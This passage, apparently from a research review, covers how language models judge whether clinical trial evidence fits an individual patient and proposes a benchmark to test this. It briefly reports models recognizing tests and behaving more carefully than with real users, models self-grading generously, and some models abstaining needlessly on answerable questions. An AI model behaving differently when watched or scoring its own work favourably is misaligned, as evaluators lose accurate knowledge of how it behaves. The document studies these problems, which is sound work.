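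Much of GPT-5.4's difficulty was with the arithmetic. When Lee and colleagues let it run Python code, its overall score rose from 51% to 71%, and its score on questions about the data rose from 45% to 73%. Showing it charts instead of numbers lowered the overall score to between 34% and 37%. A user who wants an AI to analyze a long log may therefore get better results by asking it to calculate with code.

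In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pasted Fitbit data into the prompt of a model they call GPT Health. Five physicians and medical students compared its sleep advice for 30 people with advice from the researchers' own small model, and checked both against the data. GPT Health averaged 4.08 out of 5 for accuracy about the data, compared with 4.98 for the small model. The comparison favored the small model, because the raters belonged to the research team and the model had been trained on this kind of report. GPT Health's score still suggests that it made some mistakes about numbers in its prompt.

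Both studies test whether a model reads a record correctly. Good advice requires an accurate reading, but a model could read every number in the woman's log accurately and still draw too strong a conclusion from one switch.

### Which errors researchers have shown

The evidence differs a good deal between models, and several of those tested are no longer current.

| Error | Shown in | Absent or small in | Task |
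|---|---|---|---|
| The weight of evidence depends on its form | Most of nine open-weight models, GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 | Coin tosses |
| General knowledge replaces the person's data | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | Questions about wearable data |
| A memory profile increases agreement | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT 4.1 Mini | GPT 5.1, Llama 4 Scout | Personal advice |
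| The model applies unsuitable preferences | All ten models in BenchPreS | None | Formal messages |
| A device change looks like a health change | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | Not tested | One man's watch data |

We are only inferring that these errors would distort advice to someone like the woman, and they wouldn't all push it in the same direction. A model that relied on general knowledge would recommend A whatever her log showed, while one that deferred to her opinion would recommend B even if she had no log. None of these studies gave a model both a trial average and one person's results and compared its answer with the weighting formula's, so we can't tell from them which error would have more influence.

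## Whether models notice when the evidence does not fit

A model could read every number in the woman's log correctly and still apply the trial average to her without noticing that the trials excluded people who take naproxen daily. To avoid this, the model must recognize that the evidence covers a person poorly and say so without being asked. Most related research is about abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer because the basis for one is missing.

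### Questions with a missing fact

If a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, a chatbot cannot tell the owner how much to give without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some lack a necessary fact, and others rest on a false premise or outdated information. Recall was the share of these questions on which a model held back from answering. It was nearly perfect on a set of questions about things nobody knows but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with incomplete patient information.

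Larger Llama models did barely better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, so a user who read only the answer would have missed the doubt. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the gap between reasoning and answer is a good reason to test separately whether a model notices a problem and whether it tells the user.

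In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when they have an explicit option to abstain. They took about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from two medical question banks and used GPT-4.1 mini to remove the most important clue from each question. They then asked models the original and altered questions, both with and without the option to abstain. The table shows results for four of the models on one question bank, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no examples.

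| Model | Correct on full questions, no abstain option | Correct on full questions, with the option | Abstained on full questions | Abstained with the clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 55% | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 29% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 25% | 56% | 66% |

The three models that abstained did so only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the clue was missing, so their abstention rates mostly reflect each model's general tendency to abstain. The two Qwen models also lost many correct answers on unaltered questions. GPT-4.1 and the other GPT models never abstained. However, some published figures for GPT-4o are identical for unaltered and altered questions, which suggests an error in the data, so the zero abstention rates need checking.

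Machcha and colleagues conclude that giving models the option to abstain increases their uncertainty far more than removing a clue does. They measured uncertainty as the number of options a model would have to name to include the right one 90% of the time. At least part of the increase comes from adding the abstain option to the list. For GPT-4o mini, the average number rose from 5.71 to 6.71, an increase of exactly the one option added.

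Human annotators also judged a small sample of answers from Qwen models. They thought a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 altered questions, but the models abstained on only 5 of those 38. A clinician could reasonably have answered the other 11 despite the missing clue, so a test that treats every missing clue as a reason to abstain would mark those answers wrong.

### Gaps that leave the answer unchanged

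If a test contained only unanswerable questions, a model could get full marks by never answering. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by including cases in which some facts are missing but the remaining ones are enough to determine the answer.

The cases use clinical scores with fixed rules. The CHADS₂ score, for example, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischemic attack (a brief blockage). A total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old man with high blood pressure already has 2 points, so he is at high risk even if nobody has tested him for diabetes. A 60-year-old man with high blood pressure, no other known risk factors and no diabetes test has 1 point, so whether he is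 at high risk depends on the test. A model that always replied "unable to determine" would be right about the 60-year-old but wrong about the 80-year-old.

Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 cases for 16 such scores and tested eight models, each only on the scores it could explain correctly. With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. The next table shows how four of them did when facts were missing. In the cautious prompt, the researchers told the model to reason step by step and to choose "unable to determine" if unsure, and warned that its user would go to prison if it made mistakes.

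| Model | Answer settled, plain prompt | Answer settled, cautious prompt | Answer open, plain prompt | Answer open, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer in nearly nine in ten of the cases that didn't have one. The usual mistake was to fill the gap with a plausible value, for example by assuming that a condition was absent because the case didn't mention it. This mistake accounted for 102 of the 125 errors that the eight models made when they reasoned step by step without the warnings. An advisor would make the same mistake if it assumed that the woman takes no painkillers because her record doesn't list any.

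In tests by Watanabe and colleagues, the cautious prompt improved all eight models on the open cases, and only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the settled ones. These results are more encouraging than the researchers' claim that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless abstention. Each percentage comes from only about 20 to 30 cases, so small changes mean little. Still, the newer commercial models seem to have been too ready to answer, and a warning partly corrected this without visibly worsening their results on the settled cases.

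These cases require the same reasoning as trying both a low and a high value of τ. But the scores have exact thresholds, whereas nobody has published a rule for how much naproxen use would make a trial's result unreliable.

When the answer is uncertain, an advisor can often ask a question instead of abstaining. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that questions a simulated patient until it has enough evidence for a diagnosis. The system gives extra weight to guideline evidence about the patient's population group. Its diagnostic accuracy was about 4% higher than that of the best earlier method, and its conversations were about seven rounds shorter. These results measure how accurately and quickly the system reaches a diagnosis, so they can't show whether it notices when no guideline fits.

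### When a known fact rules the evidence out

A model may have every fact it needs and still recommend a treatment that won't work for the patient. Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) tested this with cancer drugs in *From Mutation to Medication*. Some mutations make a tumor resistant to a drug that works against similar tumors. For example, a tumor with the mutation ABL1 T315I will not respond to imatinib. A model that has only learned to associate the gene with the drug may recommend imatinib anyway.

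The researchers took 1,464 cases of drug resistance from five expert-maintained databases. Each prompt named the cancer, the mutation and a proposed drug. Models could strongly recommend the drug, suggest considering it, call the evidence insufficient or advise against it. The researchers counted the first two responses as endorsements. For comparison, they added cases in which the mutation makes the tumor more sensitive to the drug.

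| Model | Endorsed the drug despite resistance | Endorsed the drug when the mutation favored it |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 22% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 82% |

These figures come from the main database, which supplied 312 of the resistance cases. Qwen endorsed nearly everything, so we can't tell from its 81% whether it took the mutation into account. A fairer measure compares cases with the same gene and the same strength of evidence. On that measure, Claude Opus 5 endorsed drugs 40 percentage points more often when the mutation favored them, and GPT-5 39 points more often. Qwen showed no measurable difference. Ashrafi and Daneshjou chose this measure after their preregistered test had given weak results, so they call it exploratory.

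The endorsement rates also depend on whether the database is right. A second database covered 175 of the 312 cases but confirmed resistance in only 41 of those. In these 41 cases, four models from three companies each endorsed the drug at most 2.4% of the time. Much of the apparent failure therefore occurred where the evidence for resistance was weak or disputed. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 still strongly recommended the drug in 39% of the confirmed cases.

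No clinicians answered the same cases, so we can't tell whether doctors would have endorsed fewer than 22% of them. The descriptions also left out earlier treatments, so the study tests whether a model accounts for one decisive fact about a tumor, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and not how it uses a patient's history.

### Models that know about a problem and ignore it

Ashrafi and Daneshjou separately asked seven of the models whether each mutation causes resistance to the drug. The models said yes in 64% to 89% of the resistance cases, but they sometimes endorsed the drug anyway. Claude Opus 5 endorsed it in 10% of the cases in which it had identified the resistance. GPT-4o mini identified the resistance more often than any other model, yet endorsed the drug in 78% of those cases.

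The researchers then reminded the models of their own answers. GPT-4o had endorsed 60.5% of the drugs for which it had correctly stated resistance. That fell to 0.9% when the prompt quoted its answer back to it, and rose to 95.2% when the prompt falsely attributed the opposite conclusion to it. A general instruction to consider the evidence, without a quoted conclusion, changed endorsement by only about one percentage point on average across the seven models. So the models seem to have followed whatever conclusion the prompt attributed to them. Claude Opus 5 changed much less, from 10% to 18% under the false attribution, and that change could be due to chance.

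This may matter for an assistant with memory. If its notes from an earlier conversation include its conclusion that B was better for the woman, it might repeat that conclusion without checking the log. Ashrafi and Daneshjou didn't test conclusions that came from someone else, so we don't know whether a model would follow the woman's own opinion as readily.

The models did better when they were given the relevant evidence than when they relied on memory. When the prompt included the database's statement about the mutation, strong recommendations of drugs that wouldn't work fell to between 0.3% and 3.5%. That statement contained most of the answer, and a real advisor would first have to find it. Still, the result supports looking up a trial's exclusion criteria instead of recalling them.

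### From guidelines to patients

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, compared what models know with what they do for a particular patient. Physicians wrote 1,536 items and linked every medical claim in the scoring criteria to a passage in a guideline or another source. Ten models earned the following shares of the available points:

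| Task | Items | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question about a named guideline | 319 | 97.5% to 99.7% |
| Short case with an explicit question and only the facts needed | 852 | 29.2% to 65.8% |
| Full laboratory report with no stated problem | 365 | 18.2% to 44.7% |

Some wrong options in the multiple-choice questions gave advice that didn't apply to the population being asked about. The models nearly always avoided the wrong options, so they can apparently reject such advice when they see it next to the right answer. They did much worse when they had to find the right evidence themselves, though differences in the tasks' format and scoring may explain part of the gap.

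On the laboratory reports, the models earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant findings, but only 17% for matching them to evidence and 16% for recommending what to do next. Zhao and colleagues caution against reading too much into the matching score. Those points required an answer to state the rule it relied on and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points because it didn't cite anything. Every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, which fits this explanation.

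The materials were all in Chinese, and no physicians took the test. Longer answers also scored higher, by about 6 percentage points per extra 1,000 characters in an experiment with two of the models. The main limitation for the question of coverage is that physicians had checked that the evidence behind each criterion applied to the patient. The open-ended cases therefore test whether a model can find applicable evidence, but they don't test whether it notices a poor fit.

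Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on real records from 405 cancer patients, giving them the information available at 941 points in the patients' care. One of their scores covers whether a model correctly describes the patient's current state and judges whether the evidence is sufficient for a decision. The models' averages on this score ranged from 35 to 83 out of 100. Because the score combines the two skills, it can't show how well the models judged evidence alone.

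The researchers also varied how they asked, and all 30 models made worse decisions when given a broad request than when given one focused on the task. A detailed checklist improved decisions, but the answers contained more unsupported claims and broke more safety requirements. People who want advice usually ask broad questions, such as which drug to take. A model that would spot the naproxen problem when working through a checklist may therefore miss it when the woman asks only about A and B.

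### Trial criteria and conflicting records

Several research groups have built systems that compare patients with real entry criteria, but the purpose is to help patients join trials. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), clinicians reviewed the trials that a system called TrialGPT 2.0 recommended for each patient and labeled each one as recommended, eligible but not recommended, or ineligible. In one case, the system rejected a trial that suited the patient's tumor because the patient had received another treatment after a certain drug, which the protocol didn't allow. Checking whether a trial's evidence covers a patient requires the same attention to detail.

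However, a high score for matching shows only that a model can find the mismatch, and the right answer for an advisor can be different. A matching system should reject a deaf woman for the childbirth trial of warm compresses mentioned earlier, but an advisor should tell her that the result probably applies to her. For the woman on naproxen, a matching system can stop once it finds the exclusion, but an advisor must also explain that naproxen probably favors B.

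In research on matching, *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) draws two distinctions that an advisor needs. It separates a history nobody has established from a symptom the patient has denied. It also separates an exclusion that is false for a patient from one that doesn't concern patients of that kind. For example, an exclusion for pregnancy is false for a woman who isn't pregnant and irrelevant for a man.

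The matching tests are also incomplete. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes changing the decisive facts about ineligible patients to see whether the system would then accept them. It did not test the reverse, in which a new fact makes an eligible patient ineligible, as happens when an advisor learns about the naproxen. The paper also acknowledges that its test material may contain too little conflicting evidence.

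Tests of whether models follow guidelines can penalize a justified exception. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), a model grades each answer only on whether it includes the guideline's essential ideas, and an answer that contradicts the guideline fails. An advisor that correctly explained why a recommendation didn't suit a patient could therefore fail. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate medical AI, argues that guidelines don't describe optimal or personalized treatment, and that doctors routinely have to resolve conflicts between guidelines, new evidence and their own experience.

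Published studies do not seem to have tested whether a model given a trial's result and its real exclusion criteria applies the result to someone the trial excluded. They also do not seem to have tested what a model does when a person's own record contradicts the population evidence, as the woman's log does. Such tests may exist, since the field is large and fast-moving, but the studies closest to the question don't include them.

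### Which abilities researchers have measured

The best evidence on whether models notice a poor fit concerns missing facts. Models often fail to notice them, and ClinDet-Bench shows that some also abstain when they have enough information. Evidence about known facts that rule out a treatment is limited to tumor mutations, where a database can supply the expected answer. Researchers have not measured whether a model can tell an exclusion that changes a drug's effect from one that doesn't, or whether it notices when a long personal record casts doubt on a population average.

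Much less research has examined whether models tell users that the evidence does not fit. AbstentionBench counted caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, so a stock warning to see a doctor might have counted too. The abstention study, ClinDet-Bench and the resistance study all made models choose from a fixed list of answers, so a model could choose "insufficient evidence" without explaining what was missing or how the patient differed from the people studied.

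The 17% score that Zhao and colleagues warn about may be the closest measure of disclosure. The prompts didn't ask for sources, so the score partly reflects how often models volunteered the basis for their conclusions. A low score doesn't prove that the conclusions were wrong. But if an advisor leaves out the basis for its answer, the woman can't discover that the trials excluded people who take naproxen.

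## Building a test of recognition and disclosure

Researchers could test whether a model detects and reports a poor fit between trial evidence and a person by combining methods that have already been used separately. The test below is a proposal, so its scores are invented. One set of cases varies whether the trials cover the person, and another varies the person's own record.

### Matched cases and decoys

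Each case starts with a real trial that compared two treatments and published its entry rules. The test's author writes a question from a person who meets every rule, then changes one phrase so that the person falls outside the trial in a way that matters. The author also writes decoys, which differ from the original question in ways that shouldn't affect the answer.

In a test based on the woman's trials, every version could have the same age, blood pressure and question ("Which drug should I take?"). The versions would differ only in what she does about her knee and when she took part in a study of a sleep app. Suppose the trials also excluded anyone who had joined another study in the past three months.

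| Version | Her knee | Sleep-app study | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Uses a heat pad every day | Last year | Recommend A without a warning about coverage |
| Outside | Takes naproxen every day | Last year | Explain the exclusion and make a weaker case for A |
| Decoy: irrelevant exclusion | Uses a heat pad every day | Last month | Recommend A |
| Decoy: old exclusion | Took naproxen until last year | Last year | Recommend A |

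A model will fail on the woman who joined another study last month if it only checks people against entry rules, and on the woman who no longer takes naproxen if it reacts to the word "naproxen".

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest existing template for such cases, a set of paired medication questions. The questions in each pair differ in one patient detail, which decides whether a safety rule applies. For example, older adults need a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol if a measure of kidney function is below 30, so a man whose result is 52 does not need one. The 28 AI models tested did better when the detail triggered a warning (58% correct) than when it removed one (37%). On average, they answered both questions in a pair correctly only 20% of the time, a weakness that a test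 without decoys would miss.

Decoys have to be plausible. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) added odd or even case numbers to patient descriptions and found no systematic effect on models' decisions, but a model that ignores a case number could still be misled by a real but irrelevant entry rule. *MedEinst* (2026) uses a subtler distraction, keeping the same family history in both versions of a case while changing one decisive item in the patient's own history.

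The test should include two versions of every case, one with the trial report in the prompt and one without it. If a model fails only without the report, it probably couldn't find or recall the trial's entry rules. If it also fails with the report, it had the rules but didn't use them.

### Confirming the answer key

At least two clinicians should independently judge every version before seeing any model's answer. They should decide whether the person meets the entry rules, whether the difference could change the choice of drug, and which drug it would favor. Eligibility is usually clear from the rules, but deciding whether an exclusion matters takes judgment.

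Clinicians will sometimes disagree. The experts who checked the medication questions initially agreed on 85.3% of them, and Hou and colleagues dropped the questions that the experts still disagreed on after discussion. Agreement may be lower on this test, because the physicians who graded answers for Zhao and colleagues agreed least about whether an answer had applied evidence correctly. The test's author could keep disputed cases in a separate set, where the right response is to say that the effect of the difference is uncertain.

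Clinicians should also check the wording of each version. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* used a language model to change patients' eligibility for real trials, and a clinician who reviewed a sample of the edits found only about 80% valid. An invalid edit might accidentally change a second fact or make the record contradict itself.

Every entry in the key should cite the trial's rule and the evidence that the difference matters. A vote among models can't replace this evidence. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, describes a billing question on which eight of nine models agreed but contradicted the official source. On a question about rheumatic fever, the key was wrong, and 19 of 28 models had followed the current guideline. The best confirmation would be a later trial that included the people the earlier one left out.

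### Scoring three abilities separately

To test recognition, the tester gives the model descriptions of the trial and the person, then asks whether the trial's result applies to that person and which difference between the person and the trial's participants matters. The model must answer correctly on both the decoys and the outside cases.

The disclosure test starts a new conversation and gives the model only the person's ordinary question. The model gets credit if it names the relevant difference and says which option that difference favors. This conversation must be separate from the recognition test, because a direct question about coverage would remind the model to mention it.

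**Change in advice.** After the model answers the ordinary question, a follow-up message asks for its best estimate of A's advantage. The estimate for the woman on naproxen should be less favorable to A than the estimate for the inside version, and the decoys should not change the estimate. The recommendation for her may stay the same, since naproxen might reduce A's advantage without reversing it.

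The tester should also ask whether naproxen can weaken a drug like A. Watanabe and colleagues checked knowledge in this way before testing judgment, so that they didn't mistake ignorance for poor reasoning. The combination of scores then helps to locate the problem:

| Recognizes the gap when asked | Discloses it unasked | Changes its advice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | It lacks the relevant knowledge or can't apply the rules |
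| Yes | No | No | It can find the gap but doesn't look for it in an ordinary question |
| Yes | No | Yes | It allows for the gap, but the user can't check how |
| Yes | Yes | No | The warning has no influence on the advice |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It handles the case well, if it also passes the decoys |

A developer would need a different remedy for each failure. An instruction to check the entry rules might help a model that recognizes gaps only when asked, but it won't supply missing knowledge. A model that also changes its advice for the decoys is probably reacting to any unusual detail.

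A model can mention a fact without using it. Hou and colleagues examined wrong answers to questions in which a patient detail should have removed a warning. The models mentioned the detail in 85.6% of these answers, yet kept the same choice of drug in 69.8%. The trial-matching study found a similar problem after removing from patients' records the reasons models had given for rejecting them. Among the cases that passed an automatic check, the most responsive system reversed its decision in 65% and the least responsive in 27%. Invalid edits may explain some of these failures, but a stated reason is weak evidence of what determined a model's advice. The tester should therefore compare the advice a model gives to two people who differ only in the detail being tested.

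### Scoring disclosure

Suppose two models each answer 100 outside cases and 100 inside cases. Model 1 warns about coverage in 80 of the outside cases and 60 of the inside cases. Model 2 warns about it in 55 of the outside cases and 5 of the inside cases.

| Model | Warnings in outside cases | Warnings in inside cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 2 | 55% | 5% | 50 points |

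Model 1 catches more of the real gaps, but model 2's warnings are more often correct. If half of users are outside the evidence, a warning from model 1 raises the probability that a user is outside it from 50% to 57% (80 of 140 warnings), while a warning from model 2 raises it to 92% (55 of 60). Without a warning, the probability is still about a third with either model, so the lack of a warning isn't very reassuring.

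The standard error of the difference, if all cases are independent, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of outside and inside cases with a warning. This gives about 6 points for model 1 and 5 for model 2, so the 95% ranges are roughly 8 to 32 and 39 to 61. The gap of 30 points between the models has a standard error of about 8, which makes it very unlikely to be due to chance. But a test of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting only gaps of about 23 points or more. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well models summarize clinical evidence, doesn't rank models whose scores differ by less than its detectable difference.

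Matched cases are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, which usually makes the comparison more precise because the same questions tend to be hard for both. For the same reason, the analysis should keep the outside and inside versions of a case together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects this approach to methods for comparing more than two models.

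Taking several cases from one trial, by contrast, increases the standard error. Suppose the 100 pairs came from only 25 trials, and results within each trial had a correlation of 0.5. Model 1's standard error would rise from 6 to 10 points, and its 20-point difference would barely be statistically significant. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Rewording a case many times creates the same problem, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit when estimating uncertainty.

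Repeating a question can reduce the noise in a model's answers, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of repeats could remove more than two-thirds of it. Once the tester has a few answers per case, adding new trials is better.

The tester can also run checks with expected results. Two runs of the same model should get about the same score. A model told to put the same warning on every answer should score zero, and one told to compare the user with the entry rules should score well. If the second model doesn't, the cases or the grading may be at fault.

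### When misses and false alarms have different costs

Subtracting one warning rate from the other gives misses and false alarms equal weight if half of the users are outside the evidence, but a missed gap may do more harm than a false alarm. If it does r times as much harm, the total harm over the 200 cases is 20r + 60 for model 1, which misses 20 gaps and gives 60 false alarms. For model 2, which misses 45 gaps and gives 5 false alarms, it is 45r + 5. Model 1 is therefore the better choice when r is above 2.2.

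By that point, however, warning everyone would produce a smaller loss than either model. It would cause 100 false alarms and no misses, for a loss of 100 whatever the value of r. Both models exceed that loss once r is above about 2.1, so model 1 is never the best of the three options.

This calculation assumes that people take in every warning. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) cites research showing that people who see similar warnings repeatedly come to treat them as background text, so false alarms do extra harm that the calculation leaves out.

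Which model is better also depends on the proportion of users outside the evidence. If it were one in ten instead of one in two, a miss would have to be about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm before model 1 was better than model 2. A published result should therefore give the two warning rates separately, so that readers can decide how to weigh misses against false alarms. It should also distinguish false alarms on decoys from those in ordinary inside cases, since the former are harder to avoid.

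### Varying the personal record

The test needs a separate set of cases to measure how much weight a model gives to someone's own results. The person should meet every entry rule in these cases, so that poor coverage doesn't affect the answer. The author then varies four features of the record:

| Feature | Versions | Effect on the personal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | More comparisons should increase it |
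| Blinding | She knew which drug she was taking, or did not | Blinding should increase it |
| Form | Raw log, or a summary with the same information | None |
| What she hopes to hear | A is better, or B is better | None |

Using every combination produces 32 versions of each case. The prompt should also give the trial average, τ and σ, because the correct weight depends on them. A second run without τ and σ would show what the model assumes about them. That run has no exact correct weight, but the weight should still rise with the number of comparisons.

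Suppose the population value is +2, the personal value is −6, and the model forecasts an advantage for A of −4. The personal weight it used is

w = (population value − forecast) / (population value − personal value) = (2 + 4) / (2 + 6) = 0.75

If the record contains four comparisons, with a τ of 4 and a σ of 8, the reference weight is 0.50 and the forecast should be −2. The model has weighted the four comparisons as if there were 12. This could change the woman's decision, because she would accept B's ankle swelling only for an advantage of at least 3 mm Hg, and the model's forecast meets that threshold while the correct one does not.

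But a single forecast can't show why the model was wrong. It might have used the correct weight of 0.50 and then shifted the result 2 mm Hg toward B for some other reason, which would also produce −4. To tell these explanations apart, the tester can change the personal value to −2 and leave everything else the same. A model with a weight of 0.75 should now forecast −1, while one with the correct weight and a fixed shift should forecast −2. The weight is the change in the forecast divided by the change in the personal value. Li and colleagues used the same idea in their coin-toss experiments.

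The population and personal values also need to be far apart. If they were +2 and +1, rounding the forecast by half a point would change the calculated weight by 0.50.

The effect of the woman's hopes is easier to report in mm Hg. If the model forecasts −4 when she hopes for B and −1 when she hopes for A, with identical evidence, then changing her stated hope has moved the forecast by 3 mm Hg.

### How the test could mislead

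Stock disclaimers are the most obvious problem, because a model could seem careful by adding the same advice to every answer. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models and noted whether each one recommended professional help and whether it included a disclaimer. The tester should count such statements separately from disclosure. *FIGS* (2026), a test of how models respond to personal disclosures, fails a model if it could have written all its replies without knowing what the person disclosed. The grader can apply this rule by moving a warning from the outside answer to the inside answer and giving it no credit if it still makes sense there.

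Flathers and colleagues found that many models gave clinicians consultation-style responses and other users simpler, more hedged advice. The tester should therefore keep the same speaker in all versions of a case. A second set of cases could ask the questions in a doctor's voice, with its own inside versions for comparison.

**Cues in the wording** could reveal which person is outside the trial. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) had a model retell medical cases in different voices. The retellings with financial or cultural framing were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added some medically relevant detail. If outside cases were longer or more detailed, a model could learn to base its warnings on that difference. Changing only a single phrase avoids this, as *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does when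 it adds one piece of social information to a fixed case. Some of the trials in the test should also admit people who take naproxen, so that the word "naproxen" alone doesn't reveal the answer.

Graders can introduce their own errors. Testers often use a language model to grade answers because physicians' time is expensive. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians declined to grade more often as questions got harder, with the median rate rising from 2.7% to 13.7%, while seven of the nine models declined at most 0.51% of the time. Four of the five models that graded their own answers also scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than models from other families did.

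The test should therefore use two graders from different families than the model under test, without telling them which version they are grading. Physicians should review every disagreement, along with a random sample of the answers on which the graders agree, because two models can make the same mistake. The sample also makes it possible to correct for the graders' errors. If a grader detects 95% of real disclosures but wrongly finds one in 10% of the other answers, a true difference of 50 percentage points between outside and inside cases would appear as 42.5, because these errors multiply it by 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85.

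A model that saw the cases during training may remember the answers. In *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from the period covered by its training data, but nearly 10 percentage points less on newer ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found a similar pattern across 38 models. Using new trials helps, but a model may also do worse on them because it lacks recent medical knowledge, so the prompt should include the trial report. The test could also include a fictional trial that resembles a famous one but has a different entry rule, so that a model relying on its memory of the original would get the answer wrong.

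Besides keeping the cases private, testers should renew them regularly and report when each trial appeared and when the model's training data ended. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one.

Models that recognize a test may behave more carefully than they would with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test conversations from real ones. They scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted. Before using the test cases, the tester should mix them with real conversations and ask the model under test which are which. The real conversations should contain replies from the same model family, because differences in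 style between families distorted the results in *EvalDetectBench*.

The tester can then rewrite the most recognizable cases and compare how often the model discloses gaps in cases that look like tests and in cases that don't. If it does so mainly in the first group, its score probably overstates how often it will disclose gaps to users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another check that compares how often a model mentions being tested, during evaluations and in ordinary use. It cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

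Finally, a one-turn case doesn't let the model ask about anything the user left out. Real patients may not volunteer the relevant history, as *KlinikeBench* (2026) points out, and the woman may not realize that her painkiller matters. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models made only about half as many correct diagnoses when they had to question a patient as when they had a full written record. Nearly all of their questions were relevant, but the models collected little of the available information and usually stopped early. A good score on one-turn cases is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do in conversation.

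The remedy is to run some cases with a simulated user who mentions naproxen only if the model asks about other medicines. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which a second model plays the user and the last turn must contain a final answer, so the model can't keep asking questions indefinitely. The simulated user should work from a fixed list of facts so that it doesn't invent new ones, such as another illness, during the conversation. The model should get full credit if it asks about painkillers and then allows for the naproxen in its answer. If it never asks, it has failed to identify the missing information, even if its answer is consistent with everything the user told it.
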